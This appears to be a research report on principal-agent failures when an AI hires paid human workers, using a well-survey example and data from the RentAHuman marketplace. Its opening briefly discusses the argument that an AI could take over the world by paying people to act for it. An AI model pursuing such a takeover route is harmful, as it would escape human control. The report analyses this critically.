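# Principal-agent failures when an AI directs paid human intermediaries

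## Why would an AI pay people for knowledge, and why might they fail it?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another party that has its own interests and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Landlords face it with tenant farmers, and shareholders with company managers. Much of the economic theory goes back to Jensen and Meckling (1976). As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarizes it, delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the two sides want different things and monitoring is costly.

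Papers on AI mostly treat a person as the principal and software as the hired party. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, uses the economists' definition to help design ways of delegating tasks to AI systems. But an AI system can also set a task, pay a person to do it and rely on the result. The system is then the AI principal, and the person is the hired person, or worker. (Economists call the hired party "the agent", but here the word has only its AI meaning, which is software built on a language model that takes actions by itself.) RentAHuman, a marketplace for such hiring, opened in early 2026, though The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick.

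Hiring people for their knowledge is relevant to a dispute about whether a very capable AI could quickly take over the world. Understanding AI's November 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argued that chess had misled people. A chess program can see the whole board, so more computing power always helps, but most tasks that matter also require knowledge, much of which is in the heads and private databases of millions of people. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* similarly objects to forecasts of fast progress on the grounds that better algorithms cannot learn from data that nobody has collected.

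Part of the 2023 essay has aged badly. Its author expected AI performance on many tasks to level off near the human level, and by July 2026 the AI laboratory Thinking Machines could list mathematics beside chess as a field where models race ahead without people. But Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* keeps the argument about knowledge for nearly everything else. Chess and mathematics, it points out, have goals that one can write down and no hidden facts, whereas a shop or a kitchen runs on know-how that is local and soon out of date. (The company builds models for customers to adapt with their own knowledge, so the argument suits its business.)

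A reader who commented on the 2023 essay at Understanding AI replied that an AI could get money and pay or persuade people "to be its hands". Adam Elkus had already countered this argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He imagined hucksters cheating a scheming machine, whose data turn out to be bogus and largely the output of other AI systems. Elkus granted that this does not refute the takeover stories, and a later part of this report considers how far it limits them. Both arguments rely on a claim about knowledge that is much older than the dispute.

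### Dispersed and tacit knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) on the grounds that the facts an economy depends on never exist together in one place. Besides scientific knowledge, they include "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which warehouse has surplus stock, or which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. Nearly everyone has some knowledge of this sort that nobody else has. A planner cannot collect it as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decisions, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the world. He also wrote that such knowledge is of use only if its holder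 makes the decisions or they are made with his "active coöperation", which is what an AI that hires people is trying to buy.

There are things "we know but cannot tell", as Michael Polanyi (1962) put it in *Tacit Knowing*, and paying people does not obviously remove this difficulty. A cyclist can keep his balance without knowing how, or while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. A doctor learns at the bedside to spot a disease from signs that he could not have learned to see from a textbook. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. In Polanyi's account, we rely on many small clues while attending to the whole they make up, and we lose the whole if we turn our attention to the clues. This know-how, which its holder can use but cannot fully put into words, is tacit knowledge. Polanyi thought studies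 of movement could recover some of what a skilled body does, but never all of it.

Some economists have begun to doubt that these barriers will last. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager has a physical asset, such as a café, and local knowledge without which the asset is worth nothing. If the knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the parties produce more when she owns the café, because her effort to learn the neighbourhood's tastes then earns her a return even if she falls out with headquarters. If AI can write the knowledge down and move it, that advantage disappears, and the best ownership arrangement depends on the gains from coordination. Central ownership is then certain to produce more when λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which directing both cafés jointly multiplies the return on a manager's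 extra effort, and α is the share of that return, for her own café, that she could secure without headquarters. If she could secure a fifth of it, a λ above 1.6 is enough.

As evidence that AI can move such knowledge, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, where software that reads the tills' records can give a fuller picture of a shop's customers than the shopkeeper once had, and to systems that learn from the telemetry of self-driving fleets or from transcripts of expert workers. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* offers a similar argument on the planner's behalf. A bank manager may judge a borrower by posture and rhythm of speech without being able to list the cues, yet a model trained on video, audio and biometric data might learn to reach the same verdicts. In all these cases, a machine on the spot records what happens, and a model can learn from known outcomes, such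 as loans that went bad. Many places have neither, so the AI has to ask a person for the knowledge, and the formula above has no term for a person who gets it wrong or makes it up.

### A survey of 100 wells

Suppose an AI principal is trying to predict which wells in a dry farming district will fail next summer. It pays strangers $2,000 to visit 100 farms, at $20 a visit. At each farm, the visitor measures the water depth in the well with a weighted tape, then asks the farmer which wells fail first and how the farmer can tell.

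The two halves of the job differ in their ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of the worker's report. A second visitor with a tape can check the depth, but should go soon, because water levels change with rain and pumping, and an honest figure from May may look false in July. The farmer's forecast can be checked only after the summer, when it is clear which wells ran dry but the AI principal has already had to act. The farmer's account of how he can tell is even harder to check. If Polanyi is right, a farmer may pick the failing wells correctly and explain his choice badly, or wrongly. He might say only that the water "tastes tired", and an invented answer about falling water tables and clay layers would read better than that.

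A visitor can fail the AI principal in several ways. Shirking means doing the work badly, partly or not at all, such as guessing the depth of a well after a glance down the shaft, or measuring it but skipping the conversation with the farmer. Fabrication means reporting observations he never made, such as a depth of 11.4 metres for a well he never visited. Covert model use means presenting a language model's output as his own knowledge or work, such as a chatbot's answer about what a farmer in that district would probably say. A visitor may also make honest mistakes, such as measuring to the bottom of the well instead of the surface of the water, or misunderstanding the farmer because he doesn't speak the language well enough. Penalties for cheating won't catch these mistakes.

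Economists explain the dishonest failures with two ideas, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the temptation to do less than was paid for when the principal cannot see the effort. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that people do not work as hard on somebody else's project as they would on their own. In the survey, the visitor bears the whole cost of the drive, but only the AI principal benefits from a true figure. Adverse selection comes earlier, when people decide whether to take the job. An offer tends to attract the people the principal would least want, because the principal cannot tell applicants apart. A careful person who counts the petrol and two hours on the road may find that $20 is poor pay, while somebody who has no intention of going would earn it for five minutes' typing. The fee can therefore drive away careful applicants before any work begins.

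*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) restates the standard result of principal-agent theory, that monitoring and bonding reduce the principal's loss but do not eliminate it. Bonding means that workers put up something, such as a deposit or their reputation, which they lose if they cheat. The AI principal can tolerate some bad reports out of 100, but it needs to know roughly how many are bad, and preferably which ones.

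The farmer also has his own interests, and nobody is paying him. He may exaggerate the danger to his wells because he hopes the survey will lead to a grant, or he may not mention a well he dug without a licence. Even an honest visitor would then bring back a false answer.

### Buying an action and buying a report

An AI can pay people for actions, such as moving a parcel, or for reports of what is true in some place. The commentator who spoke of hired "hands" was thinking of actions, but the early RentAHuman listings that The Decoder described included both. One was for collecting a registered package from a post office. Another offered $5 for photographs of things that an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and a third was for a restaurant review by someone who appreciates Italian food.

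When an AI pays someone to perform a task, there is usually some evidence of success that doesn't depend on the worker's word. If a parcel doesn't arrive, for example, the recipient will complain. When the AI pays for a report, it is buying the worker's word, and a review of a meal that nobody ate has the same form as a real one.

Paying for actions differs less from paying for knowledge when the principal cannot see, because it learns even of actions through reports. Symbient, an AI listed on the same site, offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign in a crowded spot, and it could know that this had happened only from a photograph or a witness. An AI that pays for physical work must therefore also pay someone to observe it, or find a substitute. This is why the listings examined in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) state what counts as completion and how the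 worker should prove it.

A false report can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose the true average depth of the wells is 16 metres and 20 visitors, spread at random over the district, never go. If they send nothing, the AI principal averages the other 80 wells. The estimate is still centred on 16 metres, and its standard error (the usual size of the chance error) grows by about 12 per cent, since √(100/80) is roughly 1.12. The AI principal also knows which 20 farms were missed and can send somebody else. If all 20 visitors instead report 10 metres, the average comes out at 14.8 metres. That figure is wrong by more than a metre, but the data look complete and the AI principal has no list of farms to revisit. A larger survey would not help if a fifth of its visitors did the same.

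Gaps in the data can also mislead. Visitors may skip the most remote farms, which may have the deepest wells. But the AI principal can at least see which farms are missing and check whether they have something in common.

Skilful fabrication does more than crude fabrication to defeat the purpose of the visits, even though it distorts the average less. A visitor who writes down the district's typical depth instead of measuring barely changes the mean, but hides the occasional well that is nearly dry, which the visits were meant to find. Hayek complained that statistics lose such differences by lumping cases together, and the fraudulent visitor does the same.

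Elkus uses Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to show what false reports do to a planner. According to his account in The New Atlantis, Vladimir Putin had cut himself off from his advisers and relied on information that passed from informants to spies to senior officers, each telling the next what he wanted to hear. With no reports at all, Putin would have had some reason to hesitate. The comparison is limited, because Putin's officers were afraid of him, while a stranger paid $20 to measure something only wants the money. But an AI could also act on a false answer without knowing that it lacked a true one.

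### What is different when the principal is an AI

A human employer in another country would have many of these problems too. The AI principal's position is unusual in a few ways, not all of them disadvantages.

An AI principal cannot visit in person to check a report, whereas an employer who lives abroad can fly in if enough is at stake, and workers know it. Unless some instrument is already in place, an AI that doubts a report has to buy another one from another stranger with the same temptations. Institutions so far give it little help. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of work up to the end of August 2026, found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and verifying arbitrary human work across institutions.

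The AI principal also sees only files and messages. A foreman can notice mud on a worker's boots, or that he becomes vague when asked about one of the farms. The AI receives a number, a photograph, and perhaps a location record and a recording of the conversation with the farmer. Everything it receives has passed through the worker's device, and a worker who never left home can fabricate or alter much of it.

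However, an AI principal can read every report closely at little cost. A person who surveys 100 farms will probably skim most of the answers and look hard at a few. The AI can compare each report with all the others, and notice that two visitors used the same odd sentence or that one man apparently measured six wells in ten minutes. It can also send every visitor a follow-up question the same evening. A human employer would have to pay a good deal for this scrutiny. But these checks detect inconsistency, so a careful liar whose figures agree with the neighbours' figures will pass, while an honest visitor to an unusual well may not.

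The last peculiarity is that the AI principal may share a language model with its workers. Zhu and Cai warn that copies of one model in a team of AI agents do not automatically supply independent evidence, because common training data, prompts and tools produce correlated errors. The warning seems to apply equally when people submit a model's answers as their own. Suppose that 30 visitors, instead of interviewing farmers, ask a chatbot how farmers can tell that a well is failing. The 30 answers will probably resemble one another and look like agreement among farmers. If the AI principal runs on the same model or a closely related one, the answers will also resemble what it would have guessed without paying the visitors $600, so it may find them especially plausible.

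## When does faking a report pay better than doing the work?

A visitor in the well survey can drive to the farm, invent a report at home, or turn the job down. Assume for now that he cares only about money and effort, and the AI principal refuses to pay for any report it finds to be fake. Let w be the pay for a visit and c what the visit costs him in petrol and time. Let f be the cost of faking a report, p the chance that the AI catches a fake, and V the value of the future work he loses if it does.

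An honest visitor collects his pay, keeps his prospects and bears the cost of the trip, so he gets w + V − c. A faker keeps the pay and the prospects only if he gets away with it, and the chance of that is 1 − p. On average he gets (1 − p)(w + V) − f. Honest work therefore pays at least as well when

p(w + V) ≥ c − f

The left side is what a faker can expect to lose, and the right side is what he saves by not going.

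The survey pays $20 a visit, and an honest trip might cost the visitor $15. If inventing a convincing report takes him $5 worth of effort, faking saves him $10. With no future work at stake, the AI has to catch half of all fakes to cancel that gain. If a language model writes the report at no cost, faking saves the whole $15 and the AI has to catch 75 per cent. A visitor who also expects future work worth $80 has $100 to lose, so catching 15 per cent is enough.

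Language models can lower p as well as f, because a fluent fabrication is harder to spot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a synthetic respondent whose answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's. Workers are deterred by their own estimate of p, so checks they don't know about may find fakes but won't prevent them.

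The AI pays $20 for every visit, but some farms cost more to reach than others. If a remote farm costs $25 to reach, an honest visitor loses $5 by going, and no amount of checking will make the trip worthwhile. Suppose that faking a report costs $5 and the AI catches 60 per cent of fakes. The visitor then earns $3 on average by faking a report from any farm. An honest visit to a nearer farm earns him $5, so fakes would be concentrated at the remote farms. Paying by distance would fix this more cheaply than extra checks.

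Not all workers are this calculating. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment by Daniel Nagin and colleagues with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, who phoned people to ask for donations. Employees whose attitude score was below the median logged 79 per cent more bad calls, the study's sign of cheating. Nagin and colleagues concluded that some employees have a conscience, and that their sympathy for the employer affects whether they consider cheating at all. The condition above is too pessimistic about some visitors, but it describes the ones the AI principal has to worry about, and the AI can't tell in advance which they are.

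### The cost of careless checks

Checks sometimes reject honest reports too. If this happens at a rate e, an honest visitor gets (1 − e)(w + V) − c, and the condition becomes

(p − e)(w + V) ≥ c − f

The incentive to be honest comes only from the gap between p and e. If fakes cost nothing to produce and there is no future work to lose, raising e from zero to 10 per cent means the AI has to catch 85 per cent of fakes instead of 75 per cent.

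Stricter checking can therefore weaken the deterrent to faking. Suppose the AI rejects any reported depth that is far from the average of the neighbouring wells, and then tightens the rule. If the chance of rejecting a faked report (p) rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but the chance of rejecting an honest one (e) rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the gap shrinks from 55 percentage points to 50, so the stricter rule deters faking less.

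Wrongful rejections also affect who takes the job. An honest visitor makes only $5 profit a trip. An e of 10 per cent cuts that to $3, and an e of 25 per cent leaves him no reason to go. Somebody who fakes at no cost is unaffected by e and makes a profit as long as any fakes get through. Careless checking therefore drives away honest workers first. More of the remaining applicants are then fakers, so the same p leaves more false reports in the data.

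### Which evidence should affect the pay?

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) shows which evidence a contract should use. In its model, the principal sees an outcome that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and the worker dislikes risk. Basing pay on the outcome encourages effort, but it also lowers the worker's pay when luck is bad. Extra evidence allows a contract that is better for both sides if, and only if, it carries information about effort that the outcome lacks. Formally, a signal y is worthless when the probability of seeing it together with outcome x, given effort a, factors as g(x, y) × h(x, a), because y then adds no information about effort once the principal knows x.

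Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the principal can find out which component failed, the repairman should get more when the fault was in a part outside his control. Readings from neighbouring wells can serve the same purpose in the survey. A reported depth of 30 metres looks less like an invention if three other visitors found that wells on the same road had dropped. Such evidence lowers e as well as raising p.

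Holmstrom concluded that even casual supervision can benefit both parties. But his theorem assumes that evidence costs nothing, and it doesn't show how much any piece of evidence is worth. When evidence is costly, he suggested seeking it only after a bad outcome or at random. An AI principal can apply the theorem more widely than most employers because it can compare reports with little effort. A second visit costs about another $20, which is a reason to reserve it for reports that look odd and a random few that don't.

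### Pay above the going rate

If a visitor dismissed from the survey can find an equally good job the next morning, the threat of dismissal won't deter him from faking reports. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built a theory of unemployment on this observation. An employer who can't watch his workers closely pays more than the going wage so that they have something to lose. When every employer does this, no employer's wage stands out, but the higher wages also reduce hiring. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly to workers again.

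In their model, deterring shirking requires a wage that exceeds unemployment benefit plus the cost of effort, k, by a premium of at least k(a + b + r)/q, where q is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers, a the rate at which unemployed people find work, b the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, and r the interest rate. Suppose the employer takes about ten weeks to catch a shirker, a new job takes ten weeks to find, and jobs otherwise last a hundred weeks. Ignoring interest, the premium is 1.1 times the cost of effort. If a new job instead takes one week to find and lasts one week, the premium is 20 times the cost of effort, which hardly any employer would pay. Online odd jobs are closer to the second case.

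V is how much more the visitor gains from future visits than from whatever else he could do, not his total pay for them. If the AI pays $20 for a trip that costs him $15, and he would otherwise stay at home, each visit is worth $5 to him. A V of $80 therefore requires the prospect of 16 more visits, or eight if the AI pays $25.

Higher pay can replace some checks, even when the worker expects no future work, because he loses more if the AI catches him faking. If the fee doubles from $20 to $40 and faking is free, the AI has to catch only 37.5 per cent of fakes to remove the incentive, down from 75 per cent. Over 100 visits, the raise costs $2,000 and saves 37.5 checks (if a check always exposes a fake), so it is worthwhile only if each check costs more than about $53. Sending a second visitor to check costs only $20, so it is cheaper than the raise, provided that the second visitor actually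 goes.

Raising pay to make up for fewer checks also makes the job more attractive to people who can only fake it. Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that all workers are identical, but some people who answer an online listing live on another continent and could never visit a farm. At $20 with a 75 per cent chance of detection, such a person earns $5 on average from a fake report that costs him nothing to produce. At $40 with a 37.5 per cent chance, he earns $25. Both offers give a local visitor just enough reason to be honest, but the second pays someone who cannot do the job five times as much on average.

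A deposit would put money at stake without raising the fee. If the visitor puts down $60, he has $80 to lose and the AI needs to catch only about 19 per cent of free fakes. Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that deposits are not a general solution because workers may not have the money, and an employer can accuse an honest worker of shirking in order to keep the deposit. Outsiders usually can't see how hard somebody worked, so they can't settle the dispute. Pay that rises with seniority creates a similar temptation, since the employer gains by dismissing people just before their higher-paid years.

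An AI principal that withholds pay faces this temptation on a small scale, because every report it rejects saves it $20. A visitor who can't tell its honest mistakes from deliberate cheating will count both in his estimate of e. A good record as an employer helps only if applicants know about it. Deferred rewards also leave the first few jobs exposed to faking. In several stylised cases without explicit deposits, Akerlof and Katz found it cheaper for a firm to pay a premium than to tolerate shirking early in the contract.

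### The part of the job that nobody measures

Suppose the AI adds a $10 bonus for each depth that a second visitor confirms. The first visitor then has good reason to measure carefully, but every minute he spends with the farmer delays his arrival at the next well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which a worker divides his attention between tasks the principal can measure and tasks it can't. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

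Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract may have no bonus when part of the work can't be measured. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, she should pay a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all his effort to being on time.

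This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. That is plausible for a builder who is already in the house, but not for a visitor who can collect the fee without leaving home. The AI principal therefore needs to make payment depend on the visit itself, and be wary of bonuses for what happens during it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also predicted that people who work from home should have stronger performance pay, because they have more competing uses for their time. The AI's visitors all work out of its sight, so it has reason to use strong incentives even where much of the job is hard to measure.

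They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. One person could measure wells for a strict piece rate, while a second talks to farmers for a flat fee. But most of the survey's cost is the drive, and the AI would pay for it twice.

Contests between workers are even riskier. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a natural field experiment covering more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers. Paying workers based on their performance relative to colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. A prize for the most informative interview with a farmer would also favor workers who invent detailed answers over honest workers whose farmers said very little.

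### Why anonymous one-off jobs are the worst case

In principle, a large enough fine makes frequent checks unnecessary. Holmstrom noted that if a check reveals the worker's action precisely and penalties can be high, an arbitrarily low chance of checking is enough. With a fine of $1,480 on top of the lost $20 fee, the AI would need to catch only one free fake in a hundred. But it can't collect $1,480 from a stranger it knows only by a username. It can only keep the fee. Economists call this cap on a worker's losses limited liability.

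The cap matters even for workers who don't mind risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral worker, because it can let him bear the consequences of his effort. A visitor would then have to compensate the AI for whatever a false depth cost it, which might be thousands of dollars. He can't do that, so the AI has to check his report.

A worker hired for a one-off job also has little future work to lose, and a ban may not take away even that if the worker can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled an online community whose members meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, members can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round, so long as no more than half of them leave each round. This fails when new names are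 free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. Everyone could instead threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single offence, but then one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for the whole community.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, when occasional mistakes are possible, no arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers until they have "paid their dues". This distrust is wasteful because most newcomers are honest, but without it V is zero for anyone who can open another account.

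### What an AI principal can change

An AI principal cannot make a stranger liable for more than he has, but it can influence most of the other terms. A later section covers how it might raise p and at what cost. Offering repeat work raises V, and an AI that needs a survey every month can do so at little extra expense. But the visitor must believe the offer, so a record of prompt payment under one lasting account helps. He should also not know which visit is the last, because, as Shapiro and Stiglitz observed, someone who is about to leave anyway might as well cheat.

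Repeat work also helps the AI learn which workers are honest. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) defines reputation as a belief about a worker's qualities, updated based on their history. Suppose half the applicants always fake their reports, and the AI catches half of all fakes and never rejects honest work. A faker then has a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four visits without being caught, and only about 6 per cent of the workers who get through all four are fakers.

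The AI can charge dues by paying newcomers less. If the first four visits pay $15 instead of $20, a visitor who loses his standing has to give up $20 to regain it. After those four visits, he has $40 at stake on each visit, and the AI needs to catch 37.5 per cent of fakes that cost nothing to make. On his first visit it still needs to catch 75 per cent, so newcomers need the most checking. Honest newcomers also make no profit on their first four trips, and many won't start.

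A marketplace could ease the problem by charging a fee for each new account, but this would exclude people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that gives each person a single identifier within a marketplace without revealing who they are. An AI principal can't issue such certificates by itself, but it may be able to choose a marketplace that does.

Grouping jobs partly gets around the cap on fines. Suppose $10 of the $15 trip is the drive, and five farms lie along one road. An honest visitor can do all five for $35. The AI offers $100 for the set, checks one farm at random, and pays nothing if that report is fake. Someone who never goes and fakes all five reports is certain to be caught and earn nothing. A visitor who goes but invents one report saves $5 and has a one in five chance of losing the $100. One reliable check for every five farms is therefore enough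 to make faking unprofitable, although a mistaken rejection now costs an honest visitor the pay for the whole trip.

These measures all work only if p is above zero. If the AI principal cannot tell a farmer's real account from an invented one, the visitor risks nothing by inventing it, whether his future work is worth $80 or $8,000. He may measure the well carefully, because someone might measure it again, and then make up the farmer's answers.

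## Who answers when an AI offers odd remote jobs?

When an AI principal cannot check a worker's answer, it depends on having hired someone who would tell the truth without being checked. Nagin's study of telemarketers suggests that such people exist, but the people who answer an advertisement for an odd job, such as looking down a well for $20, may not be among them.

The economist George Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how buyers' ignorance can empty a market of good sellers. His main example was used cars, where a lemon is a car that turns out to be bad. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and 50% more to buyers. Every car ought to sell. But buyers can't judge a car before they own it, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those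 cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. Lowering the price drives out the best of the remaining cars, so at any price p the average car on offer is worth only ¾p to a buyer, and no cars sell.

The AI principal, which offers every visitor the same $20, is in the car buyer's position but is worse off in one respect. The owner of a bad car gives something up when he sells it, so a low enough price drives him away too. A fake report takes almost no effort to produce, so fakers stay at nearly any price. Akerlof counted both the victims' losses and the honest business that cheats drive away as costs of dishonesty.

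### From 5 per cent of the public to 71 per cent of applicants

Suppose 1,050 people see the advertisement for the well survey, of whom 1,000 would do the job honestly and 50 are habitual fakers. Only 2 per cent of the honest people apply, because the rest are busy, suspicious or too far away. All the fakers apply. The AI receives 20 applications from honest people and 50 from fakers, so fakers make up 71 per cent of the applicants, though they were only about 5 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement.

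The AI then sets a test that rejects 80 per cent of fakers and 10 per cent of honest applicants. Ten fakers and 18 honest people pass, so fakers still make up 36 per cent of the workforce.

To find the ratio of fakers to honest people among those hired, one takes the ratio among the public, multiplies it by how much likelier fakers are to apply, and multiplies again by their relative chance of passing the test:

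(50 ÷ 1,000) × (100% ÷ 2%) × (20% ÷ 90%) ≈ 0.56

Fakers are 50 times as likely as honest people to apply, and the test cuts the ratio of fakers to honest people by a factor of only 4.5. The test would have to stop about 98 per cent of fakers to bring them back down to 5 per cent of those who pass. Attracting more honest people can help as much as improving the test. If 4 per cent of honest people applied instead of 2, fakers would make up 22 per cent of those who pass the original test, the same share as if half as many fakers passed.

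Fakers can also take more than their share of the work. If each of the 18 honest visitors has time for three farms, they cover 54 wells, and the ten fakers will claim the other 46. The AI could limit everyone to three farms. That would leave 16 wells without a report, which usually does less harm than having invented depths for them.

### What keeps honest people away

The 2 per cent is made up, but an offer like this has several features that would lower the real figure.

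An odd remote job offer looks like fraud. In *Homeoffice-Job macht das Privatkonto zur Durchlaufstation*, Wannenmacher (2026) reported a warning from BaFin, the German financial regulator, about supposed home-office jobs that required applicants to move strangers' money through their own bank accounts. An unemployed copywriter near Chicago told the Wall Street Journal he had tracked nearly 60,000 fake job advertisements. He says some fake recruiters collect driving licences and social security numbers to sell, according to Globes' Hebrew version of the story, *האיש שנלחם במגייסים הנוכלים, מודעה אחר מודעה*.

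Small online tasks have a history of misuse. In *Bad Job*, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino recorded 2,609 campaigns on three minor task sites in early 2020 for the US Federal Trade Commission. The average pay was 26 cents a task. More than half of the campaigns sought to influence search results, about half sought to inflate activity on social media, and many did both. Anyone who has browsed such a site may wonder why a stranger wants to know the depth of a neighbour's well, and whether he is after the water rights.

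These figures show why honest people would hesitate, but not how many do. A job's oddness also attracts some honest people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) is by a commentator who signed up with RentAHuman mostly out of curiosity. Someone might visit the first farm out of curiosity, but probably not the twentieth.

An unknown employer may not pay. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report that one of them tried a RentAHuman job, following an Instagram page as the listing asked and sending a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The risk of going unpaid deters honest visitors, as careless checks do, but hardly deters someone who puts no time or money into a report.

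Low pay deters people whose time is valuable, and they may be the best informed. A well driller who knows the district could earn far more than $20 in the two hours the job takes. An AI that accepts the lowest bid makes this worse, because someone who plans to fake the trip has no petrol to buy and can underbid anyone who would actually go.

Advertising the job remotely mainly increases the number of fakers, because people who will never make the visit can apply from anywhere, while honest applicants have to live within driving distance. If the advertisement reaches 500 fakers instead of 50, they make up 96 per cent of applicants and 85 per cent of those who pass the test.

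Higher pay reduces the share of fakers among applicants only to the extent that fakers find the money harder to collect than honest applicants do. Suppose a $20 fee attracts 50 fakers and 20 honest applicants, so 71 per cent of applicants are fakers. If a $40 fee attracts 20 more honest applicants and no more fakers, that share falls to 56 per cent. But if it also attracts another 50 fakers, the share stays at 71 per cent and the AI pays twice as much.

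### Mechanical Turk before language models

Researchers who ran surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had a similar problem before chatbots were common. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The Micro-Task Market for Lemons*, ran three surveys there between 2018 and 2020. They looked for internet addresses used to complete a survey more than once or to evade its location rules, and for answers that seemed humorous or insincere. Between 25 and 35 per cent of the data was of doubtful quality. They found no evidence of the bot epidemic that other researchers had feared, so people apparently produced most of the bad answers.

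Over the period, the number of suspicious addresses fell by almost half, while insincere answers more than tripled. A researcher who tracked only the addresses would have thought the site was improving. The bad answers also shrank the measured effects of experiments by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, as one would expect if some people answer without paying attention to what the experiment changes.

Despite the paper's title, its figures don't separate adverse selection from moral hazard. A silly answer may come from a habitual joker or from a conscientious person who got bored halfway through. The choice of marketplace seems to matter, because suspicious addresses were more common on Mechanical Turk than on the other platforms Ahler and his colleagues examined.

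### RentAHuman's workers and employers

RentAHuman is closer to the case of an AI hiring strangers. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 publicly visible listings. Ninety-nine had come through channels built for software and the rest through the website. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third paid less than $10. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers at the time, and JURIST later reported a claimed total of more than 776,000.

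The listings offered 12,049 places, because one listing may have hundreds of places. Few were filled, but the paper gives inconsistent fill rates of 97.4 per cent in one passage and 0.8 per cent in another. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 295 filled places by 303 listings. Dividing by the number of places instead gives about 2.4 per cent. The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. Even the lower total is about a hundred applications per filled place.

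A job can attract many applicants and still not get done. Futurism's *Meat Space* describes a $40 job, collecting a package from a San Francisco post office, that had drawn 30 applications but was still not done after two days. The poster may have been unable to tell the applicants apart and sensibly hired nobody, as in Akerlof's market for lemons, or may just have lost interest.

Honest workers who need the money may also give up waiting and look elsewhere, while fakers lose nothing by leaving a profile idle. The journalist Reece Rogers offered his services for $20 an hour, well below the site's default rate of $50, and then for $5. According to Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, he received no offers at either price. The full title of his own account, Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), adds that he "didn't make a single cent".

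Many of the registered workers may not exist. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI media tools, relays findings from Eva Wolfangel's investigation of the site for the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a researcher in business informatics, had found the site's internal data open to anyone and downloaded 500,000 worker profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and two-thirds of the rest contained no further information. That leaves at most about 33,000 profiles with any further information, less than 7% of the total.

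Helm also found that every profile showed zero bookings. This conflicts with the filled places that Mehta and Deshkumar counted, unless the site recorded direct bookings separately from answers to listings, which seems possible. Some people did find work later. Pérez Colomé's El País report *Hire a human* (2026) describes someone who earned $70 for holding a sign in a Budapest square for two hours.

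Duplicate profiles could do an AI principal more harm than empty ones. An empty profile wastes a message, but if one person controls ten profiles, the AI may hire him ten times and mistake his matching reports for agreement between independent workers. The duplicates that Helm found may have a more ordinary explanation, such as a software fault or an inflated headcount.

Most of the employers were people too, so all this is weak evidence about how workers respond to an AI. Alexander Liteplo, who co-founded RentAHuman, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use AI agents post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, examined 779 listings and found 676 labeled "human", 72 labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 labeled "other". Nobody can verify those labels from public data, and Mehta and Deshkumar give a reason to distrust them, because 300 of their 303 listings were labeled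 "human", including all 99 that had come through software channels. A person can also use those channels, so they don't show whether an AI posted a listing.

A few listings appear to come from an automated employer, including a set that paid people to phone organisations and report what they learned. RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator describes newer work, such as collecting data for AI and robotics companies, so better evidence may follow.

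### Accounts that change hands

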